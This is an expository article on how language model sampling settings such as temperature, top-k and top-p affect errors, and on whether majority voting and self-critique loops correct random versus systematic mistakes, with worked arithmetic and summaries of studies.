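# Using randomness and self-critique to correct language model errors

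## How a language model produces an answer, and two kinds of error

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes which words are likely to come next and writes an answer piece by piece. Some of its answers are wrong, often in fluent and confident prose, and people cannot check them all by hand. Developers therefore look for ways to have the model catch or cancel out its own mistakes, which is usually called self-correction. Some methods put the same question to the model many times and keep the most common answer, or measure the model's confidence. Others tell the model to review its work, or have it criticise a draft and write a new one. How well these methods can work depends on how the model produces an answer and on the role of chance in that process.

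### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. At each step, the model processes all the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative. A formula called the softmax converts them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A long answer takes thousands of draws, and each draw depends on the ones before it.

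Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares drawing a token to throwing a dart blindly at a line. Each token occupies a stretch of the line proportional to its probability. Even if a token with probability 0.45 is the most likely one, the dart lands elsewhere 55% of the time. The model supplies the probabilities, and somebody has to set a separate rule for choosing a token from them.

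Aboulalaâ also points out that a high probability means a continuation is typical of the text the model learned from, not that it is true, so a popular misconception can have a high probability. Later stages of training can reward correct answers, which changes the probabilities, but at each step the model still produces only a set of probabilities, with nothing to indicate which continuations are true.

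### Temperature

The most familiar control over the draw is temperature, written T. It divides every score before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its resulting probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
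|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| T = 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

At T = 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top token's probability from about 0.67 to 0.87, and raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to about 0.51. Dividing every score by the same positive number preserves their order, so no temperature can make the second-ranked token the most probable. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that temperature doesn't change what the model has learned, only how randomly the program samples from it.

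That holds for a single step, but an answer takes many steps, and over many steps temperature can change which complete answer is most common. Consider an example modelled on one in *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025). Suppose a model writes two-token answers from the letters a and b. It starts with a 40% of the time and then always continues with b. It starts with b 60% of the time and continues with a in 55% of those cases. At T = 1 the most common answer is "ab", at 40%, ahead of "ba" at 33%. At T = 0.5 the probability of starting with b rises from 60% to 69%, and the probability of then continuing with a rises as well. This makes "ba" the most common answer, at 41%, while "ab" drops to 31%.

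This is because temperature acts on one token at a time, without accounting for how each token affects the ones that follow. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) also explains that methods of this kind generally do not sample the most probable complete answers. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) reports that changing the temperature altered the accuracy and spread of individual responses but rarely changed the answer selected by voting across a group of responses.

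### Greedy decoding, top-k and top-p

As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. In the two-letter case, it writes "ba", even though "ab" is the more likely answer at T = 1. Greedy decoding should in principle return the same text every time, but small differences in how graphics chips round their arithmetic leave a little variation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) observed such variation in its own runs at temperature 0.

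Sampling has the opposite problem, because every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability, including thousands that make no sense in context. Aboulalaâ puts the combined probability of such tokens at perhaps 3% per step. Over 500 steps, the chance of drawing at least one is practically 1, and the model bases everything after a bad token partly on that token. Developers deal with this by removing the least likely tokens before each draw.

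Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. But k stays fixed, while the number of good continuations varies. After "The capital of France is" there is one sensible continuation, so k = 50 includes 49 poor ones, but at the start of a story there may be hundreds of good ones. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling under the name nucleus sampling. This method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the three-token example at T = 1 keeps two tokens, since 0.665 and 0.245 add up to 0.91. At T = 2 the same two add up to only about 0.81, so the third is kept too.

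Users of recent models often cannot set these numbers. GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p only when its reasoning effort is set to "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A user can still ask such a model the same question ten times and compare the answers, but the developer chooses the amount of randomness.

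### Random and systematic error

Suppose a railway bridge opened in 1931, and someone asks two models what year it opened. They ask each model 100 times, at temperature 1 and in a new conversation each time. The bridge and the counts are invented.

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 (right) | 40 | 40 |
| 1913 | 4 | 60 |
| Other years | 56, none more than 4 times | 0 |

Model A and model B each have a 40% chance of answering a question correctly when asked once. Model A makes random errors, which vary from one sample to the next, while model B makes a systematic error, a mistake it tends to repeat whenever it gets the same question. Taking the most common answer fixes model A completely and makes model B wrong every time. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote settles on the model's most frequent answer whether or not that answer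 is true, so more samples only make this outcome more certain.

The distinction comes from the theory of measurement. Random errors scatter repeated readings around the true value, and averaging reduces the scatter. A badly calibrated instrument shifts all the readings the same way, and *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) notes that repetition does not correct the shift. People who extract data from scientific papers have the same problem when many papers copy one wrong value. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) argues that once such an error is in the majority, no purely statistical method can distinguish it from the truth. Detecting it takes knowledge of the physics or of where the numbers came from. A language model would likewise need more than a count of its own answers, either better reasoning on a second look or information from outside.

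Greedy decoding hides the difference. At temperature 0, model A would also give the same year every time, possibly a wrong one, and a tester could not tell that its answers would vary at a higher temperature. Repetition is evidence of a systematic error only when the model had a real chance to answer differently.

Real models show both patterns. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a random digit from 0 to 9 in separate conversations. The model often repeated itself, choosing 7 about 70% of the time, where an even spread would have given 10%. No digit is a wrong answer here, but the result shows how strongly independent draws can favor one choice.

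*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined questions that do have right answers. It used 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course drew from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. A model counted as "confidently wrong" on a question if at least 80% of its samples agreed and at most 30% were right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the largest model was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions for every person who ran them. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, confident errors often had no single stable wrong answer.

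The 28% is uncertain because on average only two or three people ran each question, and a few questions probably had faulty answer keys. Part of the repetition also came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 of the questions, the content of the model's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of them. So an error can be systematic for one version of a prompt but change with another, which matters for any technique that works by changing the prompt.

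Newer models show a similar pattern on office work. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about mortgage applications, asking each question with two different sets of documents. They measured how often a model failed on the second set when it had failed on the first, and how often it failed on the second when it had succeeded on the first. If errors were independent, the ratio of the first rate to the second would be 1. It was 10.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and ranged from 3.0 to 6.8 for the other models. Toles and colleagues conclude that false beliefs, not chance, account for the overwhelming majority of the errors.

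That conclusion seems too strong for the lower ratios. Suppose a model's failures are pure chance on each attempt, with an 80% chance of failure on the hard half of the questions and 5% on the easy half. Its ratio would still be about 4.2, because a first failure is a sign that the question is hard. Gemini's 10.7 is harder to explain this way. Still, a high ratio shows that errors are concentrated on particular questions, and one has to look at the answers themselves to learn whether the model repeats the same wrong answer.

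### Four techniques and the claims for them

The simplest method combines randomness with voting. The program samples several answers at a temperature above zero and returns the most common one. Researchers call this majority voting or self-consistency. Its supporters claim that it raises accuracy without further training or outside help, and Ding treats this claim as well established.

Uncertainty tracking estimates which answers can be trusted, so that a system can withhold the rest or pass them to a person. The estimate may come from the share of samples that agree, a confidence score that the model writes out, or the probability it gives to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Toles and colleagues had models rate every item in an answer from 1 to 5 and discarded every item rated below 5, which improved the overall score of six of the seven models. All such methods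 assume that confidence and correctness match closely enough to be useful. This match is called calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

A reflection prompt is an instruction for a model to check its work before finishing, in the hope of catching errors it missed the first time. OpenAI suggests one for legal, financial and safety-sensitive questions. It instructs the model to recheck its answer for unstated assumptions, figures unsupported by the material and words like "guaranteed", and to soften or qualify whatever it finds. These changes mostly make the answer more cautious, so the model may add "probably" to a wrong year without correcting it.

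*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) describes critique-and-revise loops in which one model writes a draft, a critic comments on it, and a reviser produces a new version, with further rounds until the result meets some standard. A single model can fill all three roles, and when it does so with no new information, the process is called intrinsic self-correction. The loop has outside feedback if the critic can run the code, search the web or hear from a person. Early enthusiasm centred on intrinsic self-correction, which promised better answers without human involvement. Liangming Pan later told Communications of the ACM that people had commonly believed models could correct themselves unaided. In the same article, *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ryo Kamoi of Penn State University said the bottleneck was detecting errors.

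### What the evidence has to settle

Each of these techniques may remove systematic error or only reshuffle the answers, and the recovery rate alone can't distinguish the two. If either model in the bridge example "revised" by simply drawing a fresh answer, 24 of its 60 wrong answers would become right, a recovery rate of 40%. But 24 of its 40 right answers would become wrong, a harm rate of 60%, so accuracy would not change. A real correction of model B has to turn 1913 into 1931 more often than this redraw baseline does, without turning an equal number of right answers wrong.

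Studies differ in how much they show about these two kinds of error. Mathematical work shows what follows from certain assumptions, such as that the samples are independent, but not whether those assumptions hold. An experiment that varies only the temperature isolates the effect of randomness. Sampling one question repeatedly shows most directly whether wrong answers scatter or repeat, provided the researchers publish those answers as well as the score. Research on uncertainty can show whether a signal identifies the errors, but a person or another system still has to correct them.

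Before-and-after tests of self-critique measure the net change, which is hard to interpret without the recovery rate, the harm rate and a redraw baseline. In some experiments, researchers tell the model which answers are wrong, using oracle labels (the true answers, which a deployed system would lack). These experiments can separate a failure to notice a mistake from a failure to repair it, but their accuracy figures do not carry over to ordinary use. Comparing a model before and after training can show whether it has learned to correct itself, if researchers also check that the gain did not come simply from better first answers. When a loop with outside feedback beats the same loop without it, with the same compute, the difference measures how much the new information helped.

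## What theory predicts for voting and for revision

The mathematics of voting was developed in the eighteenth century for juries, while the mathematics of revision is newer and consists mostly of careful counting. Both give definite conditions under which a technique should raise accuracy, so researchers can check whether a language model meets them.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet studied how the size of a group affects its chance of deciding correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes his result for a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If the members vote independently, and each has the same probability p, above one half, of voting for the correct option, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1.

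Take nine votes with p = 0.6. The majority is right when at least five votes are right. The chance of exactly k right votes is

C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9 − k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of nine. For k = 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 this gives 0.251, 0.251, 0.161, 0.060 and 0.010, which add up to 0.73. Nine voters who are each right 60% of the time therefore reach the right decision 73% of the time. With 101 such voters the figure is about 98%.

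If p is 0.4, the same sum gives 0.27 for nine votes and about 0.02 for 101. Adding votes therefore makes the majority more accurate when p is above 0.5 and less accurate when it is below.

Most questions for a language model have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, extended Condorcet's jury theorem to plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. The right answer then only has to be more probable than each wrong answer, even if its probability is below one half.

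Only one of the two models in the bridge example meets this condition, though each is right 40% of the time. If model A's errors are spread evenly over fifteen wrong years, at 4% each, 1931 wins a nine-sample vote outright about 78% of the time. Model B gives only two answers, so the p = 0.4 case above applies, and a nine-sample vote gets the year right 27% of the time.

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the probability the model gives it, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. If the gap between the two leading answers is half as wide, the vote needs roughly four times as many samples to be equally reliable. Over a whole test, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions where the model's most common answer is right. Accuracy with few samples can be above or below that limit, so adding samples sometimes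 lowers the score.

### Where the correlation comes from

Voting does worse than Condorcet's jury theorem predicts, and the usual explanation is that the votes are not independent. This is true in only one sense of independence, and the distinction affects what extra samples can do.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, distinguishes a fixed problem from one picked at random. In a single court case, where the evidence and any other shared influences on the jurors are fixed, their votes are plausibly independent. But nobody can know that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, because the evidence in that case may be misleading. Over many cases, it is reasonable to think that jurors are usually right, but their votes are correlated, because one juror's mistake suggests a confusing case in which the others probably erred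 too.

Samples from a language model fit this analysis better than jurors do. If a program sends the same prompt in separate conversations with the same settings, only the random draws differ, so the samples are independent given the question. Correlation appears when results are pooled across questions, because the model's accuracy varies by question.

Suppose a test has two options per question, and a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, so its average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote over nine samples is right more than 99.9% of the time on the easy half and about 10% of the time on the hard half. The average is 55%, slightly worse than without voting. With unlimited samples, voting would score exactly 50%. Applying Condorcet's theorem with p = 0.6 for every question would instead predict 73% for nine votes.

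The *Jury Theorems* entry gives a condition that rules out such a loss. Accuracy must be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below by the same amount. In the example, accuracy is 0.2 below one half on half the questions and never exactly 0.2 above it, so the condition fails.

### Effective sample size

Statisticians often summarise correlated votes by an effective sample size:

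N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of votes, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, counting each vote as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The formula comes from the variance of the share of right votes, which is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for N independent votes. N_eff is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) applies the formula to voting by language models. With ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as about 2.6 independent votes, and a hundred count as about 3.3, which is close to the limit of 1/ρ.

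When the samples are independent given the question, ρ is the variance of the model's accuracy across questions divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy. In the example with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3, the variance is 0.09 and p(1 − p) is 0.24, so ρ is 0.375 and nine votes count as 2.25.

The effective sample size measures how noisy the share of right votes is, but not whether the answer obscured by that noise is right or wrong. In the example, nine votes are right 55% of the time. Judging by the effective sample size, we would expect them to do about as well as two or three independent votes, and three independent votes at p = 0.6 would be right 65% of the time. Relying on it alone can therefore make voting look merely wasteful when it lowers accuracy.

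Measuring ρ also requires more than one question. Nitarach tried to estimate it separately for each mathematics problem, got nineteen negative values across several models, and concluded that varied prompts had no correlation left to remove. But the estimate uses the same count of right answers twice, once for the pairs and once for the average accuracy. If v of N samples are right, the formula reduces to −1/(N − 1) whatever v is. This gives the values Nitarach reports, −0.5 for three samples and about −0.14 for eight, so their negative sign is not evidence about how the models err.

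### The ceiling set by shared evidence

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) replaces Condorcet's model with one in which the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. A larger jury averages out the jurors' independent mistakes in reading the evidence, but not a fault in the evidence itself. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every additional juror sees the same hair. Dietrich and List prove that, as the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right converges to the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

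For example, suppose the evidence points the right way in 80% of cases, and each juror reads it correctly with probability 0.6. A single juror is then right 56% of the time and a jury of nine 64%, and no jury can exceed 80%, however large it is.

When a developer samples one model repeatedly, the shared evidence corresponds to what the model learned in training and the wording of the prompt. Random error corresponds to misreading that evidence, which voting corrects, and systematic error corresponds to evidence that is misleading. To raise the limit on voting's accuracy, the developer has to change something that all the votes share, for instance by rewording the prompt, using several models or adding documents. The *Jury Theorems* entry notes that larger groups can do worse when their additional members are less competent, so adding less accurate voters may make the result worse.

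Dietrich explains why counting votes can't show whether the majority is wrong. If 95% of the votes favour one of two options, the voters' accuracy on that question is either about 95% or about 5%, and there is no way to tell which without already knowing the answer.

### What one revision does to accuracy

In revision, unlike in voting, the model sees an earlier answer before it gives a new one. In principle, this lets it find a mistake in a widely repeated answer, which counting independent answers cannot do. Revision raises accuracy only if the model corrects more answers than it spoils.

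Let a be the share of answers that are right before the revision. The revision repairs a fraction r of the wrong ones, which adds (1 − a)r to the accuracy. It spoils a fraction h of the right ones, which subtracts ah. So

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

Reitich (2026) derives this equation in *Correction and Corruption* and stresses that it is exact for any set of questions, provided the same rule scores the answers before and after revision. The equation assumes nothing about how the model works. Liu and Meng (2026) reached the same result independently in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*.

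Accuracy rises when (1 − a)r is greater than ah, or equivalently when

r/h > a/(1 − a)

This break-even condition becomes much stricter as initial accuracy rises, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more correct ones to spoil.

| Initial accuracy a | Required ratio r/h | Required r if h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.95 |

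At an initial accuracy of 95%, any harm rate above about 5.3% lowers accuracy even if the revision repairs every error. The same revision prompt, with the same repair and harm rates, can therefore help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. A stronger model also does not automatically gain more from revision, because it needs a lower harm rate to benefit. Liu and Meng found that only models with harm rates below about 0.5% avoided losing accuracy.

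The change in accuracy alone does not determine either rate. Reitich illustrates this with a published result from Huang and colleagues, who had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, review its answers to 200 school mathematics problems. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. The model may have repaired none of the 9 wrong answers and spoiled 8 right ones, a recovery rate of 0%, or repaired all 9 and spoiled 17, a recovery rate of 100%, or done anything in between.

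Sometimes an experiment's design shows how many answers revision corrected and how many it made wrong. In another run, Huang and colleagues used oracle labels to stop the model from revising right answers, and the score rose from 191 to 195. Since the model could not change any right answers, it must have corrected exactly four wrong ones. In general, though, researchers have to record what happened to each answer.

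### Repeated rounds

The simplest model of repeated revision has two states, right and wrong. In each round, a wrong answer becomes right with probability r, and a right answer becomes wrong with probability h. This is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. Liu and Meng use this model for repeated self-correction.

If a_t is the accuracy after t rounds, then

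a_(t+1) = a_t(1 − h) + (1 − a_t)r

Accuracy stops changing when the repaired answers exactly balance the spoiled ones, which happens at

long-run accuracy = r/(r + h)

Each round multiplies the distance between accuracy and this level by 1 − r − h. If r is 0.30 and h is 0.05, the long-run accuracy is 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86, and each round leaves 65% of the remaining distance.

| Round | Starting from 0.50 | Starting from 0.90 |
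|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.885 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.759 | 0.869 |
| 5 | 0.816 | 0.862 |

Both sequences converge to 0.86, one rising and the other falling. With constant rates, accuracy keeps moving in the same direction, so if the first revision lowers it, every later one will too.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained the same formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on five small open models and three commercial ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They estimated the rates from a single round, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and reported a close fit. They also varied the starting accuracy from 0% to 100% by supplying right or wrong first answers. Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, ended up near the same accuracy each time.

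Yang and colleagues call the long-run level of accuracy an upper bound, which is correct only if the model starts below it. When they used the prompt "Are you sure?" on school mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy started above its long-run level and fell towards it.

Their main experiments tested a narrow kind of revision, in which the prompt repeated the question with the previous answer and included no request for criticism. The good fit therefore supports the arithmetic of repeated rounds, but not the idea that critique works. In the test with different starting points, the experimenters supplied the first answers, and a model that gets 90% right on its own may have different rates from one that was given answers that were 90% right.

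### Why the rates do not stay constant

The recovery rate r should generally fall from round to round because the easy errors are repaired first. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 50 are careless slips that each revision repairs with probability 0.6, and 50 are systematic errors that revision never repairs. In the first round the model repairs 30 answers, so r is 30%. That leaves 20 slips and 50 systematic errors, and the second round repairs 12 of the 70, or 17%. The third repairs about 5 of 58, or 8%.

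If revision never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the formula with r fixed at 30% predicts that every error eventually disappears. In the example, however, 50 errors remain no matter how many rounds are run. A developer who measured only the first round would wrongly conclude that the method removes errors of every kind, when it removes only slips.

Yang and colleagues derive constant rates for each question, reasoning that the model sees only its latest answer. They then assume that the averages over all questions are also constant, but the example shows that this does not follow. They report that the averages stayed nearly constant for Llama3-8B. That may hold for a few rounds with a prompt that only repeats the question, but it is weak evidence that the averages would stay constant with other prompts or over many rounds.

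The harm rate can also change from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a loop in which the model checks each answer, accepts those it judges right and sends the others back for correction. Over successive rounds, the model became much worse at recognising the right answers still in the loop, which put them at risk of being replaced with wrong ones. Selection probably explains part of this decline, because the right answers that are easiest for the model to recognise leave the loop early.

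Rates also depend on the mix of questions. Reitich measured them on arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels, in a set-up where one model answered again after seeing another model's solution. When new problems had the same mix of levels, pooled rates predicted accuracy with an average error of about 0.8 percentage points. When the new problems all came from a single level, the average error grew to about 7 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to just under 4 points. It is therefore safer to treat r and h as measurements of one model, prompt and set of questions than as abilities that carry over between tasks.

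### Self-correction as a control loop

Liu and Meng describe self-correction in terms of control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots. In a heated house, a controller compares the measured temperature with the target and adjusts the heating. Engineers call the controlled system, here the house, the plant. Liu and Meng point out that in intrinsic self-correction, the same model is both the controller and the plant. Their "stability threshold" for deciding whether to run another round is the break-even condition derived above.

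*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) works out the comparison in more detail and builds a system on it. The model that writes the answer is the plant, an error detector is the sensor, and the instruction to revise is the controller's signal. Spoiling correct content counts as overshoot, and switching back and forth between two answers counts as oscillation. The comparison also suggests useful safeguards. The system keeps earlier versions, returns to the previous one if the estimated error grows after a revision, and stops when the estimate has settled.

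But a thermostat has a known target and a thermometer that doesn't depend on the heating. Here the target is an answer without errors, and nobody can directly measure how far an answer is from it. Wu and colleagues estimate the error from three signals: disagreement among five sampled answers, the model's stated confidence in each step, and the model's own check of whether each step follows from the last. They give disagreement the most weight.

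A systematic error can pass all three checks when the five samples agree, the model is confident, and the steps follow from a false premise. The estimated error is then low and steady, so the loop stops with the wrong answer. Convergence in this framework means only that the estimate has stopped changing, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### The redraw baseline

In the bridge example, redrawing the answers left accuracy unchanged, and the same holds on average for any question. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p and we draw two independent answers, the chance that the first is wrong and the second right is (1 − p)p, and the chance of the reverse is p(1 − p). These are equal, so on average a pure redraw corrects as many answers as it spoils.

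The equality holds for each question and therefore for any mixture of questions. In the earlier example with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3, a redraw turns 15% of all answers from wrong to right and another 15% from right to wrong. Since 40% of answers began wrong and 60% began right, the recovery rate is 37.5% and the harm rate is 25%. Their ratio is 1.5, the break-even ratio for an accuracy of 0.6. A model in this example would therefore correct 37.5% of its mistakes by chance alone.

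Models often keep their first answer when they revise. If a model does so 80% of the time and redraws otherwise, the flows from right to wrong and from wrong to right both shrink to a fifth of their size, so they remain equal. Unequal flows are therefore evidence that revision involves more than noise.

In a finite test the two counts will rarely match exactly, even under a pure redraw. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired before-and-after results, checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. It ignores the answers that stayed right or stayed wrong. If b answers went from wrong to right and c went from right to wrong, a pure redraw makes each direction equally likely, as with b + c tosses of a fair coin. For large counts, researchers can use the statistic

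(b − c)² / (b + c)

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. For small counts, computing the coin-toss probability directly is better.

Suppose a revision of 1,000 answers corrects 30 wrong answers and makes 18 right ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 1.2 percentage points, and McNemar's statistic is 3.0. If revision only redrew answers from the same distribution, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur roughly one time in ten. With 40 answers corrected and 20 made wrong, the statistic is 6.7, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance a little more than 1% of the time.

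The test requires the number of answers repaired and the number spoiled, not just the net change. In the GPT-4 result that Reitich analysed, the score fell by eight. If the model repaired no answers and spoiled eight, a redraw would produce a split at least that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If it repaired nine and spoiled 17, a redraw would do so about 17% of the time, and the drop could easily be noise. The published totals therefore don't show whether the revision had any effect.

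### Two limits of the comparison

Revision can correct real errors even when it breaks as many answers as it fixes. For example, a model might fix 20 systematic errors by recognizing its mistakes and change 20 right answers to wrong ones out of needless doubt. Accuracy would not change and McNemar's test would show no significant difference, but a developer who could prevent the new errors would have a useful method.

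Repeated sampling can help distinguish a revision that removes a systematic error from one that only redraws the answer. Suppose a researcher draws 50 first answers to a question and all of them are wrong. The model's chance of a right answer on a single draw is then very probably below 6%. If half of its revisions of those answers are right, redrawing can't explain the improvement. Revision has removed a systematic error, because it reaches an answer that the model almost never gives on its own. Recovery rates averaged over a whole test do not show this, because most recoveries may come from questions the model could already answer on some attempts.

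Unequal flows between right and wrong answers do not prove that the critique caused the difference. The redraw baseline assumes that the second answer is as likely to be right as the first. But a revision prompt usually leads the model to write more, which may improve its answer whether or not it uses its first attempt. If the first answer is right with probability 0.5 and an independent second one with probability 0.6, then 30% of answers go from wrong to right and 20% from right to wrong. On a large set of questions, McNemar's test would easily detect this difference, even though no critique took place.

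Wu and colleagues' results show how much extra computation can improve accuracy. On their 440 reasoning tasks, GPT-4 scored 58.4% with a single answer, 67.5% with a plain vote over five answers, and 79.8% with their full system. The full system therefore gained 21 points over a single answer, but the vote alone gained nine. Even the vote used fewer samples than the full system, whose detector draws five answers each time it runs. The detector runs on the first draft and again after each of up to three revisions, so it can draw twenty samples in addition to the revisions.

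If the remaining errors are systematic, a vote over twenty samples might do no better than a vote over five, in which case most of the other 12 points would come from the loop. Wu and colleagues did not run that comparison. To attribute a gain to the critique, an experiment has to compare it with a method that uses the same amount of computation without a critique, such as a larger vote or a longer first attempt.

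## Experiments that vary the sampling temperature

The most direct test of whether randomness corrects errors is to change only the temperature. For a while, the accepted answer was that it makes little difference. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested nine models on multiple-choice problems, using five kinds of prompt and temperatures from 0 to 1.6. It found no statistically significant difference in accuracy across temperatures from 0 to 1. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) object that this analysis averaged over the prompts, which could hide an effect confined to one of them, and that it included no reasoning models.

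An average score that stays the same across temperatures can also hide many changed answers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 15% chance on each of another 40, where it usually gives the same wrong answer. If greedy decoding always gives the most common answer, it gets the 60 right and the 40 wrong. At temperature 1, the model loses about 6 of the 60 and gains about 6 of the 40, so its score is still about 60 even though about 12 answers have changed.

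Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, also found that temperature made little difference, this time with newer models. Their 1,094 questions concern facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and full credit requires recalling both accounts. They ran four open models at temperatures 0 and 1 with everything else fixed. The share of questions with full credit differed between the two temperatures by at most 0.46 percentage points, or five questions, and the difference was not significant for any model under McNemar's test. A single random draw therefore did not measurably help these models give both accounts. More reasoning, by contrast, raised the share for one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, by about 13 points.

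### Where a higher temperature does harm

Some tasks are more sensitive to temperature. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) asked six models to turn written descriptions of mechanical systems into simulation code, at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. A program then compared the code with an expert's version. Scores barely changed for two of Google's Gemma 4 models. The other four did worse at higher temperatures when they answered without reasoning, and Ministral 3 fell the most, from 54% to 42%. One of those four, gpt-oss:20b, did better at higher temperatures with its reasoning turned up.

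A small loss of reliability at each step is enough to cause a fall of that size. If a simulation depends on 20 choices and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, the whole simulation is right 54% of the time. At 95.8% per choice, it is right 42% of the time.

In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) also tested a temperature above 1. The experiment ran thirteen open models, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters and reasoning mode off, at temperatures 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. At each temperature, every model answered 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with ten options per question, three times. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10.

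In the six fragile models, the share of responses that hit the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers did not rise. La Rosa used another model to classify a sample of the Llama-3.1-8B responses that hit the limit. It classified all of those generated at temperature 1.3 as degenerate text and all of those generated at 0.7 as coherent text that the limit had cut off. For three of the six models, the responses that finished at 1.3 were about as accurate as greedy decoding on the same questions.

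The damage from high temperature comes mostly from derailment, in which a few improbable tokens send the rest of the text off course. Longer answers give this more chances to happen. La Rosa tested three models at temperatures up to 2.0, and each collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro, where responses are about twice as long, than on GSM8K. The damage also depends on how a model was trained. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but had different later training, and Hermes lost 19 points while Llama lost 38.

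The MMLU-Pro questions in the main test all came from business, a narrow sample. On a second set from all 14 subjects, though, Llama-3.1-8B again had a much larger drop than two other models. At temperature 1.0, twelve of the thirteen models still kept their accuracy, which agrees with the 2024 result.

### Truncation samplers and the dispute over min-p

Top-k and top-p sampling discard improbable tokens before each draw, so they should prevent derailment. Two newer methods, min-p and top-nσ sampling, have the same aim. Min-p ties its cut-off to the most probable token and discards any token that falls below a chosen fraction of that token's probability. If the fraction is 0.05, a token needs a probability of at least 0.045 when the top token has 0.9, but only 0.005 when the top token has 0.1. The filter is therefore strict when one continuation dominates and loose when many are plausible.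 Top-nσ works on the scores before the softmax and keeps the tokens within n standard deviations of the highest score. Changing the temperature scales the scores and their standard deviation by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

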